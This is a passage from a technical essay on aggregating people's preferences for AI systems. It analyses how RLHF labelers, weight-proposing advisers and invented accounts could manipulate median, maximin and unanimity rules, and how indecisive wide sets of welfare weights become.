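The algorithm combines a median with a worst-case calculation, and the proof of the first guarantee makes it possible to separate their effects. With perfect estimates, every confidence set shrinks to a single point, so there is no worst case to consider. The median alone then makes honesty the best choice. A labeler has nothing to gain if the median for a feature already has the sign they want, and if it has the wrong sign, they can't change that by pushing their own coefficient further in the direction they want.

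Honesty is also still the labeler's best strategy if the algorithm knows the labeler's own coefficients exactly and is uncertain only about everyone else's. The labeler has an incentive to lie when the algorithm must estimate the labeler's own coefficients too. Suppose Ann has made about 170 comparisons. The margin of error is about 0.3, so her preference for X could be between −0.1 and 0.5. Cat has made about 1,500, so hers is between 0.1 and 0.3. Ben clearly prefers Y. The median could now be as low as −0.1, and the cautious response is to give X and Y equally often.

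If Ann picks X about 12 more times than she honestly would, her estimated preference rises to 0.5, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8. The lowest possible median is then Cat's 0.1, so the model always gives X. Ann gains 0.1 by lying, which the pessimism makes possible in this case.

Such exaggeration can reduce welfare, though Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it can't, because it only protects a sign that was already correct. The sign that the majority prefers isn't always the one with the higher total. When Ann lies, the total for the three labelers falls from 1.45 to 1.40.

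If the AI is pessimistic but doesn't use a median, Ann has to tell a bigger lie, but it can still work. When only Ann and Ben take part and the AI adds up their preferences, she has to claim a preference for X of more than 0.5 if the estimates are exact. If both estimates have a margin of 0.3 and the AI assumes the worst, she has to claim more than 1.1 for the AI to always give X. She can do that by picking X just over 75% of the time, provided the method allows preferences that strong. More comparisons shrink the margins, so she has to exaggerate less.

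The algorithm's resistance to lying is no evidence that a range of welfare weights would deter liars. Like the maximin rule, the algorithm chooses the option with the best worst case over a set, but its set represents uncertainty about what people want, not about how much each person should count. In this research, MaxMin-RLHF comes closest to an AI with a range of weights, and it rewards understating.

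### Turning reports into votes

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons instead of estimating each person's preferences separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the training questions resemble the ones the model gets in use, the model affects people's welfare exactly as if it picked a labeler at random for each question and let that labeler choose. With equal numbers of comparisons from Ann and Ben, the model would give X about 46% of the time. If Ann always picked X, that share would rise to 69%. If Ben then always picked Y, the share would fall to 50%, and neither could exaggerate any further.

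In general, a labeler whose answers are somewhat random always gains by exaggerating a little more, so there is no best report. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, only the direction of their preferences matters and honesty is best.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, cites work showing that RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which gives labelers a reason to misreport. This seems to conflict with what Wojtowicz and colleagues found, but the two results apply to models that choose answers differently. If a model always gives the answer with the highest score, Ann can lower Y's score without hurting herself by voting for Z, an answer with no chance of winning, over Y. The model that Wojtowicz and colleagues study varies its answers in line with the votes, so Ann's false vote would make it choose Z over Y more often when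 it faces those two, and she would be worse off.

Their broader method describes each model by its "impact", a list of how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum, over all features, of their coefficient for that feature times the model's impact on it. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best model for a given set of welfare weights is a standard optimisation problem.

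The same description yields a family of strategyproof rules called voting by issues. For each question the model will face, a person's report counts only as a vote for one of two answers. A majority vote can settle the question, as can any other rule under which extra votes for an answer never make that answer less likely. A liar can change only their own votes, and each false vote can only push the result toward the answer they dislike.

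Random dictatorship belongs to this family. It doesn't require a separate model for each person, because a single model that varies its answers can match its average effect, or come as close as desired.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the improvement over choosing at random. They prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible improvement, whereas the limit of $1/k$ applies to total welfare. For Ann and Ben, a random dictatorship is a coin toss between X and Y, so it achieves none of the possible improvement of 0.075, even though it gives them 86% of the best total. In real preference data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited, but these calculations assumed that everyone's recorded choices were honest.

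Voting by issues and the median algorithm both avoid the strictest limits on truthful methods by breaking a large decision into two-sided questions that the model can settle one at a time. An AI that has to choose one indivisible option out of several can't do this.

For developers who care more about protecting people than about preventing lies, Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive models that maximise total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare above a minimum. These models in effect maximise a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight on anyone who would otherwise fall below that minimum. Who gets the extra weight depends on what people report, so these models too can reward people for seeming worse off.

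Suppose the floor lets nobody lose more than 0.05 compared with a coin toss. If Ann honestly reports that she prefers X by 0.2, the model has to give X at least 25% of the time. If she claims to prefer it by 0.4, the model has to give X at least 37.5% of the time. Another version in the paper sets each person's floor as a share of the most they could gain. This removes this particular advantage, because exaggeration then raises the permitted loss too.

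In the chatbot data, most of the loss from the floors came from protecting a few people in ways that made everyone else worse off. Someone who joined this group by lying could therefore do a lot of damage.

### Experiments with liars

All this evidence against existing training methods is theoretical. No published experiment appears to test whether human labelers, or language models acting for them, discover and use these lies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes labelers as answering strategically once they understand how a method combines their answers, but many may never learn how it does so or may not care what the model does. The Llama-2 experiment on payments involved real training, but its designers chose the lies in advance.

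The closest thing to a test with a strategic participant is a small 2020 simulation by Fickinger and colleagues. They studied robots that learn from several people's demonstrations, a kind of "multi-principal assistance game". In the simulation, a robot learned from two people moving around a grid. One was always honest, and a program worked out the best false demonstration for the other.

The robot matched the average of the demonstrations it saw, so the best lie was to exaggerate. If Ann wants the robot to visit a place six times and Ben demonstrates two visits, she should demonstrate ten, because the average is then six. The program found the best demonstration very quickly, so such a robot wouldn't be protected by lies being hard to work out.

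Fickinger and colleagues then made the liar care about the direct results of their own demonstration as well as the robot's later actions. Once those results mattered more than about 100 times as much as the later actions, honesty was the better choice and total welfare rose significantly. They also prove that, if payoffs are whole numbers, honesty is always best once this factor exceeds the largest payoff available in a single step. They suggest that Tay, the Microsoft chatbot, would have stayed polite if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. Labelers who compare answers on a screen usually face no such consequences.

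## Where the set of weights comes from, and how reports can change it

Somebody has to choose Ann's range of weights, which we have taken as given so far. A stakeholder who can influence that choice may have less need to lie about utilities.

### Comparisons that hardly anyone disputes

The oldest justification for using a set is that people can make rough comparisons of welfare but not exact ones. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had treated welfare as either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. Everyday judgements, like the one about Nero and the Romans, fit neither assumption. Sen therefore developed a continuum of assumptions between these extremes.

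Each rough comparison that people accept rules out some weights. Suppose they agree only that a gain of 0.7 for either Ann or Ben matters at least as much as a loss of 0.3 for the other. If Ben gains and Ann loses, this means that

$$0.7\,(1-w)\ \ge\ 0.3\,w,$$

so Ann's weight $w$ can be at most 0.7. If Ann gains and Ben loses, her weight must be at least 0.3. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore contains exactly the weights that fit this one judgement. If people also agreed that a gain of 0.6 matters at least as much as a loss of 0.4, the range would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6.

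Pivato supports such judgements with extreme cases and with choices people make about their own lives. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any plausible account of welfare. Someone deciding whether to get an education or try psychotherapy is choosing between future selves with different tastes and beliefs, which is much like comparing different people. Pivato represents these judgements as an incomplete ranking of combinations of physical and mental states. If Zara and Juan live in similar circumstances, the ranking may leave open which of them is better off. But many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague, don't need more precision.

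Some of the evidence for such comparisons is easier to fake than the rest. An AI can often check facts about health or income. But one of Pivato's constructions relies on whom people envy or pity, and if an AI asked about these feelings, stakeholders could misreport them too.

### What Harsanyi's theorem says about a set

The extension of Harsanyi's theorem by Danan and colleagues supports the use of a set in a different way. Suppose every person has a complete ranking of lotteries based on expected utility, with utility function $u_i$. Society's ranking may have gaps, but it must be transitive and continuous, and it must satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change how they compare. Society then respects every unanimous preference exactly when it ranks one lottery above another by the agreement of all the functions in a set

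$$\mathcal U_0=\Big\{\sum_i\theta_i u_i+\gamma\;:\;(\theta,\gamma)\in\Phi\Big\},$$

where $\Phi$ is a convex set of nonnegative weights $\theta_i$ and constants $\gamma$. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, this is the unanimity rule with an admissible set.

The theorem doesn't support the maximin rule to the same extent, because maximin violates independence. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to Ann and Ben both score 0.3, but a coin toss between them scores 0.5. Independence requires all three to be equally good.

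The theorem also doesn't determine how large the set should be. A single weight vector satisfies it, and so does the set of all weight vectors, which gives the Pareto criterion. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) adds a second principle, that if nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. This matters when people are unsure of their own preferences. Ann and Ben aren't, so for them the principle only requires the set to contain at least one weight vector. The width of the range has to come from something else, such as rough comparisons or a group of people who propose weights.

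### Combining several proposals

Suppose three advisers each propose a range for Ann's weight. The first proposes 0.4 to 0.6, the second 0.3 to 0.6, and the third 0.45 to 0.7. The AI could take the union, which admits every weight that any adviser allows. It could take the intersection, which admits only weights that all of them allow. Or it could take the middle one of the three lower limits and the middle one of the three upper limits. The results change as follows if the third adviser proposes something else:

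| Third adviser's proposal | Union | Intersection | Middle limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.3 to 0.72 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.45 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 only | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 only | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 1 | Empty | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Suppose the AI follows the unanimity rule and X is the default. The union of the original proposals is the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the AI moves to Y. If the third adviser raises the upper limit to 0.72, X beats Y at that weight, so the AI keeps X. Nobody has lied about a utility, and few people could say why 0.72 is less reasonable than 0.70.

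An upper limit of 1 has a larger effect because it gives Ann a veto over every change. If 100 stakeholders each proposed a weight of 1 for themselves, they would each have a veto, as they would under the full set of weights.

Under a union, no adviser can remove a weight that another has proposed, so an extreme proposal can block a change but can't force one. A maximin agent is less sensitive to such proposals in this example. If Ann's weight ranges from 0.3 to 1, the agent still chooses Y, by 0.40 to 0.32. Raising the upper limit can't get Ann X unless all the other proposals keep her weight above one half.

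The intersection has the opposite weakness, because it gives the most power to the adviser with the narrowest range. An adviser who claims to be certain can settle a choice that advisers who admit to being unsure would leave open. Suppose two cautious advisers propose weights for Ann of 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.8. The intersection is 0.3 to 0.8, and X and Y are unranked because Y wins at 0.3 and X wins at 0.8. If a third adviser proposes exactly 0.8, the intersection contains only that weight, so the AI becomes a fixed-weight agent and X wins by 0.52 to 0.46. If the third adviser had proposed exactly 0.3, Y would have won.

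If one proposed range doesn't overlap with the others, the intersection is empty and the AI needs a fallback. If the AI keeps the default, anyone who can propose a range can block a change by disagreeing. If it uses equal weights, anyone who prefers the result at equal weights has a reason to disagree. Suppose two advisers propose 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.75 to 0.9, so that X would win. A friend of Ben's can get Y instead by proposing 0.1 to 0.2.

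*The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2025) studies how to combine ranges and excludes the intersection because it can be empty. With a fallback for that case, the AI's range can shrink when everyone's proposals get wider. Suppose two advisers propose 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, and the AI uses the gap between them, 0.4 to 0.6. If both become less certain and propose 0.2 to 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.8, the intersection is only 0.49 to 0.51.

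### What unanimous advisers can require

Research on incomplete preferences helps show which of these sets are reasonable when the advisers are honest, but the theorems don't cover lying. Each adviser's range gives a set of weighted sums, so we can treat advisers as people with incomplete preferences and apply the two principles that Kurata and Nakamura discuss.

The first principle is that if every adviser ranks Y at least as high as X at all the weights they allow, the AI should too. To guarantee this for all possible options, the AI can use only weights that some adviser allows, or averages of them. The second principle is that if no adviser can say that X is at least as good as Y, the AI shouldn't say so either. When the advisers' ranges overlap, the AI must therefore include every weight that all the advisers allow. Together, the principles permit the intersection, the union and many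 ranges in between, including the one given by the middle limits. If the proposals don't overlap, the AI's range must include at least one weight from the gap, such as a weight between 0.3 and 0.6 for proposals of 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.8.

Research on beliefs gives a stronger argument for the intersection, but it doesn't carry over to weights. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, restate a 2016 theorem about people who each consider several probability distributions plausible. If people's tastes differ enough and society respects every unanimous preference, society can use only distributions that are plausible to everyone whose tastes it counts. If no distribution is plausible to everyone, society has to give somebody a weight of zero.

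Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that letting people grade distributions by plausibility doesn't solve this. Society still has to ignore someone unless there is a distribution that everyone finds most plausible. Even people with very similar beliefs may have no such distribution.

These results are so strict partly because people can agree for incompatible reasons. Ann and Ben may both favour a bet because each expects to win it, and a society that respects this agreement relies on beliefs that can't both be right. Advisers who propose weights don't have this problem if they all use the same reported utilities for Ann and Ben. They disagree only about how much each person should count, so the AI can respect their unanimous judgements without restricting itself to the intersection.

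### Asking for ranges without rewarding extreme ones

In the table, the middle limits stay the same whatever the third adviser proposes, because the other two advisers have the same upper limit and the third adviser's lower limit is always the highest. In general, one adviser can move these limits, but only as far as the others' proposals allow. *Aggregating value ranges* proposes this method, called the median rule, for cases such as combining climatologists' predicted ranges of future warming, where each climatologist may exaggerate to pull the combined range towards their own.

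The median rule is strategyproof if each proposer has a favourite range and always prefers a range whose limits are closer to their favourite limits. As with the median of labelers' preferences, a proposer who exaggerates in the direction they want doesn't move the result. Miller shows that the same holds for other rules that pick limits by position, such as the second-lowest lower limit and the second-highest upper limit. The union is also a rule of this kind if the AI fills any gaps. Averaging the limits isn't strategyproof, because every exaggeration would move the result.

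Yu proves in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) that for an odd number of proposers, the median rule is the only strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and never picks a range when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. For an even number, no rule has all these properties. So Ann and Ben can't solve the problem on their own, but adding a neutral third person might help.

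If a rule is strategyproof in this sense, people do best by naming the range they would most like the AI to use, even if they consider other weights fair. Miller's main model concerns judgements about what is acceptable, which can differ from what people want for themselves. If the AI has to choose between two options, a higher weight for Ann never hurts her, so her favourite range contains only a weight of 1 for herself. Ben's favourite range contains only a weight of 0 for Ann. Taking the union of these proposals and filling the gap gives the full range from 0 to 1.

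If a neutral adviser adds a proposal of 0.3 to 0.7, those become the middle limits, so the adviser effectively decides. If Ann's friend takes the adviser's place and also proposes 1, both middle limits are 1, so Ben's welfare no longer counts. The median rule therefore protects against a self-interested minority but not a self-interested majority.

People can also manipulate the median rule by working together. Suppose three people want ranges of 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The median rule gives 0.3 to 0.7. If the first person cares mostly about the lower limit and the third mostly about the upper one, both can propose 0.2 to 0.8. The rule then gives that range, and each gets the limit they care about most. Yu proves that the only strategyproof rules immune to such deals either fix one of the limits in advance or depend on only one person's proposal.

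### Invented stakeholders

A person who can't change the range of weights may still be able to change who has a weight. Many online services can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person, so a stakeholder could invent other stakeholders by opening more accounts.

Suppose an AI serves ten people and can keep the current plan or adopt a new one. Nine of them value the current plan at 0.5 and the new one at 0.8. The tenth, Ann, values the current plan at 0.6 and the new one at 0.4. She reports her own values honestly but also invents an eleventh person who values the current plan at 1 and the new one at 0. The maximin and unanimity agents below guarantee everyone 60% of an equal weight, and the remaining 40% of the total weight can go to anyone.

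| Agent | Ten real people | With one invented person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | New plan, 0.76 to 0.51 | New plan, 0.69 to 0.55 |
| Maximin | New plan, 0.62 to 0.51 | Current plan, 0.53 to 0.41 |
| Unanimity, with the current plan as default | New plan | Current plan |

Under equal fixed weights, the invented person has a weight of one eleventh, or about 0.09, and Ann would need to invent three such people to keep the current plan. The maximin agent gives the invented person a weight of about 0.45 when it scores the new plan, because that person seems to be the worst off. The unanimity agent considers the same weight, and it keeps the current plan even if the invented person claims a loss of only 0.3.

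The effect of inventing people, like the effect of lying about utilities, depends on the shape of the set of weights. If no weight could be more than 7/3 times another, one invented person wouldn't alter the maximin agent's choice, but would still narrowly block the change under unanimity.

Ann could also get her way by lying about herself, for example by claiming a loss of just over 0.35 under this unanimity rule. Inventing people is more useful to her if the AI can check her own report, and it also works for outsiders who have no right to a say.

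An invented person can change a maximin agent's choice without preferring either option. Suppose one option gives nine people 0.8 and the tenth 0.1, while another gives everyone 0.6. The maximin agent picks the second, by 0.60 to 0.48. If someone adds an invented person who reports 0 for both, the agent picks the first, by 0.40 to 0.33. The invented person is now the worst-off under both options and gets all the extra weight, so the real person at 0.1 no longer gets any of it. An invented person with no preference would not change the choice of an agent with equal fixed weights, which would pick the first option either way.

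### Rules that make extra identities useless

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under several names. Research on such rules mostly concerns votes and rankings rather than utilities, but it shows how much a group has to give up to get such a rule when people can easily create extra identities.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers rules that don't use chance and requires that nobody can gain by casting the same vote several times or by staying away. An extra copy of a vote then can't change the result. If it improved the result for the voter, people would cast copies, and if it made the result worse, someone with those preferences would stay away. So 99 votes for X and one for Y must have the same result as one vote for each. A rule that treats all voters and both options alike can't settle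 that one-to-one tie without something like a default.

A rule that uses chance can treat the options alike, but it hardly responds to the votes. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, lets people cast different votes under different names and describes every rule that satisfies the requirements. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks any option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options and picks the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if voters disagree. If there are only two options and one gets 100 votes while the other gets one, even the best such rule tosses a coin.

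The unanimity rule with a default and the full set of weights passes this test when there are two options. Anyone who dislikes a change can already block it under their own name, and anyone who likes it can't outvote an objector by inventing supporters. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a related result by Fioravanti and Massó for groups that choose which of several objects to include. If people judge each object independently of the others, the only suitable rules are to include an object when at least one person wants it, or to include it only when everyone does.

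A narrower set of weights doesn't give this protection, because the number of people on each side matters again. Inventing a person helped Ann because her own honestly reported loss of 0.2 wasn't enough to block the new plan, as it would have been with the full set of weights.

Making identities costly allows a group to respond to numbers again. In Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, every voter can cast one vote for free, and each further vote costs $c$, measured as a share of what winning is worth to them. If both options have votes and A has at least as many as B, the best rule for two options picks A with probability

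$$\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac12+c\,(x_A-x_B)\right\},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the numbers of votes. If $c$ is 0.15, an option with three votes beats an option with one 80% of the time. One more vote raises the chance of winning by at most 0.15, so it is never worth its cost. As the number of voters grows, the rule almost always picks the majority's favourite.

This result assumes that people pay for their own false votes. If supporters of the same option can share the cost, the group needs a rule that favours the majority much less. When $c$ is 0.1 and each side has between one third and two thirds of the voters, the best such rule picks the minority's favourite at least 40% of the time in large elections.

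If a point of utility is again worth $100 to Ann, keeping the current plan is worth $20 to her. Suppose she reports honestly under her own name and knows the other reports. Under equal fixed weights, she must invent three people to keep the plan, so a cost of $7 per invented person is enough to deter her. Under the maximin and unanimity rules in the table, she must invent only one, so deterring her takes a cost of more than $20.

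Wagman and Conitzer mention CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are hard for computers, as one source of such costs. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* treats these puzzles as reducing false identities without eliminating them, and examines statistical ways to judge whether an election result is correct despite those that remain. As software gets better at opening accounts and solving puzzles, the cost of an identity may fall, and services may have to check identities directly.

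### Fixing the set before people report

The AI can prevent some of this manipulation by fixing its set of weights before it receives any reports. Once Ann's and Ben's utilities are known, anyone who controls the upper limit can see that 0.70 leads to Y and 0.72 keeps X. Before the reports arrive, an adviser who wants to help Ann in this case can't know whether the limit needs to change, or by how much.

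Yu's analysis includes a rule that returns the same range whatever people propose. No person or group can manipulate this rule, but it returns that range even when everyone agrees on a different one. An AI with a fixed set would have the same problem if it discovered after the reports that Ann was seriously ill and everybody, including Ben, thought she should count for more.

If stakeholders choose the set in advance, they will still argue for higher weights for themselves. Ann, for example, doesn't need to know anyone's utilities to want a higher weight. Neutral advisers would help with this, whether or not they act early.

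Fixing the weights also doesn't fix the exchange rate between Ann's reports and Ben's. If Ann multiplies both her utilities by 1.5, she reports 0.9 for X and 0.6 for Y. For an AI that compares weighted totals, this is equivalent to multiplying the ratio of her weight to Ben's by 1.5. The official range is still 0.3 to 0.7, but in terms of her true utilities it now runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. X wins at the top of that range, so under the unanimity rule Ann can keep X if it is the default. All the other lies about utilities that work with a given set of weights still work.

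Invented people are also a problem if the AI fixes only a formula, such as guaranteeing everyone 60% of an equal weight, because the formula produces a new set of weights whenever someone joins. To prevent this, the AI has to fix the list of stakeholders as well and check that each of them is real. But a fixed list may leave out people who later turn out to be affected, so the AI needs a way to add them, and a dishonest stakeholder may try to use it to add invented people.

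An AI that makes many decisions can revise its set of weights between them. If it bases the revision on past reports, people have a reason to lie now to get a better weight in later decisions. It could instead rely on facts it can check, such as medical records, or on advisers who have no stake in the next decision. Even then, it should fix the new set before it asks anyone about the next options.

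## How much indecision a wider set costs

As the admissible set widens, the unanimity rule leaves more choices to a default, a lottery or further judgement. The maximin rule almost always selects an option, but that option may have somewhat lower average welfare than another.

### Two people

Suppose a change would raise or lower Ann's welfare by one amount and Ben's by another. Draw it as an arrow, with Ann's change running across the page and Ben's running up it, and let every direction be equally likely. Half the time they both gain or both lose, and every weight vector agrees. Otherwise one gains and the other loses, and the weights disagree if neither amount is more than $k$ times the other, where $k=(0.5+d)/(0.5-d)$ as before. In each of the two contested quarters of the circle, these directions cover an angle of

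$$\arctan k-\arctan\frac1k=2\arctan(2d).$$

Adding the two angles and dividing by the full circle, $2\pi$, gives

$$\text{undecided share}=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(2d).$$

| Ann's admissible weights | Factor by which a gain must exceed a loss | Undecided comparisons | Possible improvement missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.5 | 12.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.33 | 24.2% | 7.2% |
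| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4 | 34.4% | 14.3% |
| 0 to 1 | No limit | 50% | 29.3% |

When utilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in earlier sections, weights from 0.3 to 0.7 leave almost the same share of cases undecided, 24.5%. Ann and Ben disagree in all of these cases. Since they disagree in half of cases overall, the rule fails to settle nearly half of their disagreements.

The last column gives the share of the possible rise in average welfare that the AI misses if it keeps the default whenever it is undecided and equal weights are in fact correct. This share is $1-1/\sqrt{1+4d^2}$. It is much smaller than the undecided share because the AI is mostly undecided about changes that would make little difference to the average.

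Even when equal weights are wrong, an agent with a wide set of weights can miss more of the possible improvement than one that uses equal weights. If Ann's correct weight is 0.7, an agent with equal fixed weights misses 7.2% of the possible improvement, while a unanimity agent with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 misses 13.8%. The fixed-weight agent makes some harmful changes, but it also makes many good ones that the unanimity agent rejects. The unanimity agent's caution is worthwhile only if harmful changes are worse than missed improvements of the same size.

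### Larger groups

Suppose the gains of $n$ people are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the AI admits every weight vector in a ball of radius $\rho$ around equal weights. The weighted total can then differ from the average gain $\bar x$ by up to $\rho\, s\sqrt{n-1}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gains within the group.

The largest ball without negative weights has radius $1/\sqrt{n(n-1)}$. If the AI's ball has $L$ times that radius, the total can differ from $\bar x$ by up to $Ls/\sqrt n$. All the weights therefore agree when

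$$\frac{|\bar x|}{s/\sqrt n}>L.$$

The left side is the absolute value of a Student $t$ variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Statisticians use this variable to test whether an average differs from zero. For two people, $L$ equals $2d$ and the result is the same as before. Ann and Ben's range gives $L = 0.4$.

With ten people, the undecided share depends heavily on the shape of the set:

| Admissible set for ten people | One person's weight | Undecided, honest reports | Undecided, full exaggeration |
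|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, $L=0.4$ | 0.06 to 0.14 | 30% | 25% |
| Ball, $L=0.5$ | 0.05 to 0.15 | 37% | 25% |
| Ball, $L=1$ | 0 to 0.20 | 66% | 66% |
| No weight above 7/3 times another | 0.05 to 0.21 | 67% | 89% |
| Everyone keeps 60% of an equal weight | 0.06 to 0.46 | 91% | 98% |
| All weight vectors | 0 to 1 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the last column, everyone claims either the largest possible gain or the largest possible loss. The smaller balls then leave fewer comparisons undecided, because with them a majority of six to four is enough. A change needs eight supporters under the 7/3 limit, and nine if everyone keeps 60% of an equal weight.

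A ball stays fairly decisive because it doesn't let the AI raise many people's weights by the maximum at once. The 7/3 limit allows this, so the AI can give extra weight to everyone who would lose. With 100 people whose interests are independent, a ball with an $L$ of 0.4 leaves about 31% of comparisons undecided. The 7/3 limit gives a single liar little power, as earlier sections showed, but it leaves more than 99% of the comparisons undecided.

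### Shared and opposed interests

People affected by the same decision often gain or lose together. If every pair of people has the same correlation $r$ between their gains, a ball settles a comparison when the $t$ variable exceeds

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{1+nr/(1-r)}}.$$

With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, the undecided share falls from 37% to 12% at an $L$ of 0.5, and from 66% to 23% at an $L$ of 1. Even if the AI allows all weight vectors, the share falls from 99.8% to 82%. For Ann and Ben, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the undecided share from 24% to 14%, while a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 39%. If one person's gain always equals the other's loss, the rule leaves every choice undecided.

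Country rankings show the same effect in real data, although their weights apply to aspects of a country's performance instead of to people. The mathematics is the same, as Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) point out in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* when they compare their method with Sen's work on rough comparisons of welfare. In an earlier version of the paper (2009), they measured how many comparisons between countries hold whatever the weights.

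The Human Development Index combines health, education and income. If these were independent, one country would beat the other on all three, and so rank higher under any weights, in 25% of comparisons. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, the figure was 69.8%, because countries that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. When Foster and colleagues shrank the set of weights to a quarter of its full width around equal weights, 91.8% of comparisons gave the same ranking under every weighting in the set. Under the full set, the figure was 6.5% for an index of economic freedom and 1.5% for one of environmental performance. Each of these has ten components, which would have given 0.2% if they were independent.

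For two components, the share of pairwise comparisons that hold at all weights is $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two rankings order a pair the same way. Foster, McGillivray and Seth link the share to this correlation, and to statistical association more generally, in *Composite Indices*.

A high overall figure can hide indecision about close choices. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, only four of the 45 comparisons held at all weights, and 21 held across the quarter-size set. An AI that has discarded the bad options will face many choices like these. Changes over time can also be hard to judge. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2016) found that more than two thirds of countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold at every weight in its chosen set.

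Foster and colleagues measure how far a set of weights can widen before one option no longer beats the other at every weight in it. On their scale, 0 means equal weights only and 1 means all weights. Y leads X by 0.15 at equal weights, and X's largest lead is 0.2, when only Ann counts. The set can therefore widen to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.2), or about 0.43, before Y stops winning throughout. Ann and Ben's range is at 0.40, so Y still wins at every weight in it, but only narrowly. A designer could run the same test on an AI's past choices before fixing the set.

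### What maximin gives up

A maximin agent always picks an option unless two tie for the best score. If the AI uses the full set of weights, one of the tied options can be clearly better than the other. In an example from Foster and colleagues, options worth (2, 3, 3) and (2, 4, 4) both score 2, although the second is better for two people and worse for nobody.

The main cost of maximin is lost average welfare. Let $U$ be the option with the highest average utility and $M$ the maximin choice. Write $A$ for an option's average utility and $G$ for the gap between Ann's and Ben's utilities. Since $M$ has at least as high a maximin score as $U$,

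$$\text{loss}=A(U)-A(M)\ \le\ d\,\big[G(U)-G(M)\big].$$

The agent therefore gives up at most $d$ points of average welfare for each point by which it narrows the gap. Suppose one option is worth (0.9, 0.3) and another (0.5, 0.5). With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the first option's lowest score is 0.48 and the second's is 0.50, so the agent picks the second and gives up 0.1 of average welfare. The limit here is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

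For two people with utilities between 0 and 1, the loss cannot exceed $d$, and typical losses are much smaller. If all utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution, an agent with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 picks the option with the lower average utility in about 7% of pairs. Always choosing the higher average gives the largest possible improvement over a default. This agent gives up about 3% of that improvement, and the unanimity agent gives up 7.2%.

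In a large group, the loss depends on the shape of the set of weights. Suppose 99 people value an option at 0.9 and one values it at 0.1, while everyone values the alternative at 0.6. If everyone is guaranteed at least 60% of an equal weight, maximin picks the alternative by 0.60 to 0.58. One person gains 0.5, and the other 99 lose a total of 29.7. Under the 7/3 limit, the first option scores 0.88 and wins.

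### Few options can survive even when many pairs are undecided

An AI doesn't need to rank every pair of options to find a good one. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) argues that even weak comparisons between people can rule out most of the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

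Suppose Ann and Ben can have any pair of utilities on or inside a quarter circle of radius 1. The Pareto criterion permits every point on the arc. The unanimity rule keeps only the points where the trade-off rate between their utilities is within the admissible range. Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 leave the middle 48% of the arc, and weights from 0.45 to 0.55 leave the middle 13%.

Pivato's result depends on the frontier being curved. If Ben loses exactly one point for each point Ann gains, all divisions score the same under equal weights, so any range of weights around one half permits every division. The result is therefore encouraging for decisions with diminishing returns, but it doesn't help with dividing a fixed total.

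Comparisons with other people can narrow the range too. Pivato describes work by Manel Baucells and Lloyd Shapley on groups whose preferences follow from those of smaller groups. If the AI knows exactly how Ann's units compare with Cat's and how Cat's compare with Ben's, it can work out how Ann's compare with Ben's. Adding people can therefore make an AI more decisive, if each new person comes with reliable comparisons. The earlier calculations for larger groups assume no such information.

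Allowing a wide range of weights can still leave a short list of possible winners, as in Formula One. Viappiani (2020), in *Robust Winner Determination in Positional Scoring Rules with Uncertain Weights*, examined 48 seasons, each with 22 to 62 drivers. The weights were the points for each finishing position, and the only requirement was that a better position never earn fewer points. Only five seasons had a driver who won under every such system, but no season had more than eight drivers who could win under at least one.

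### Letting the weights vote

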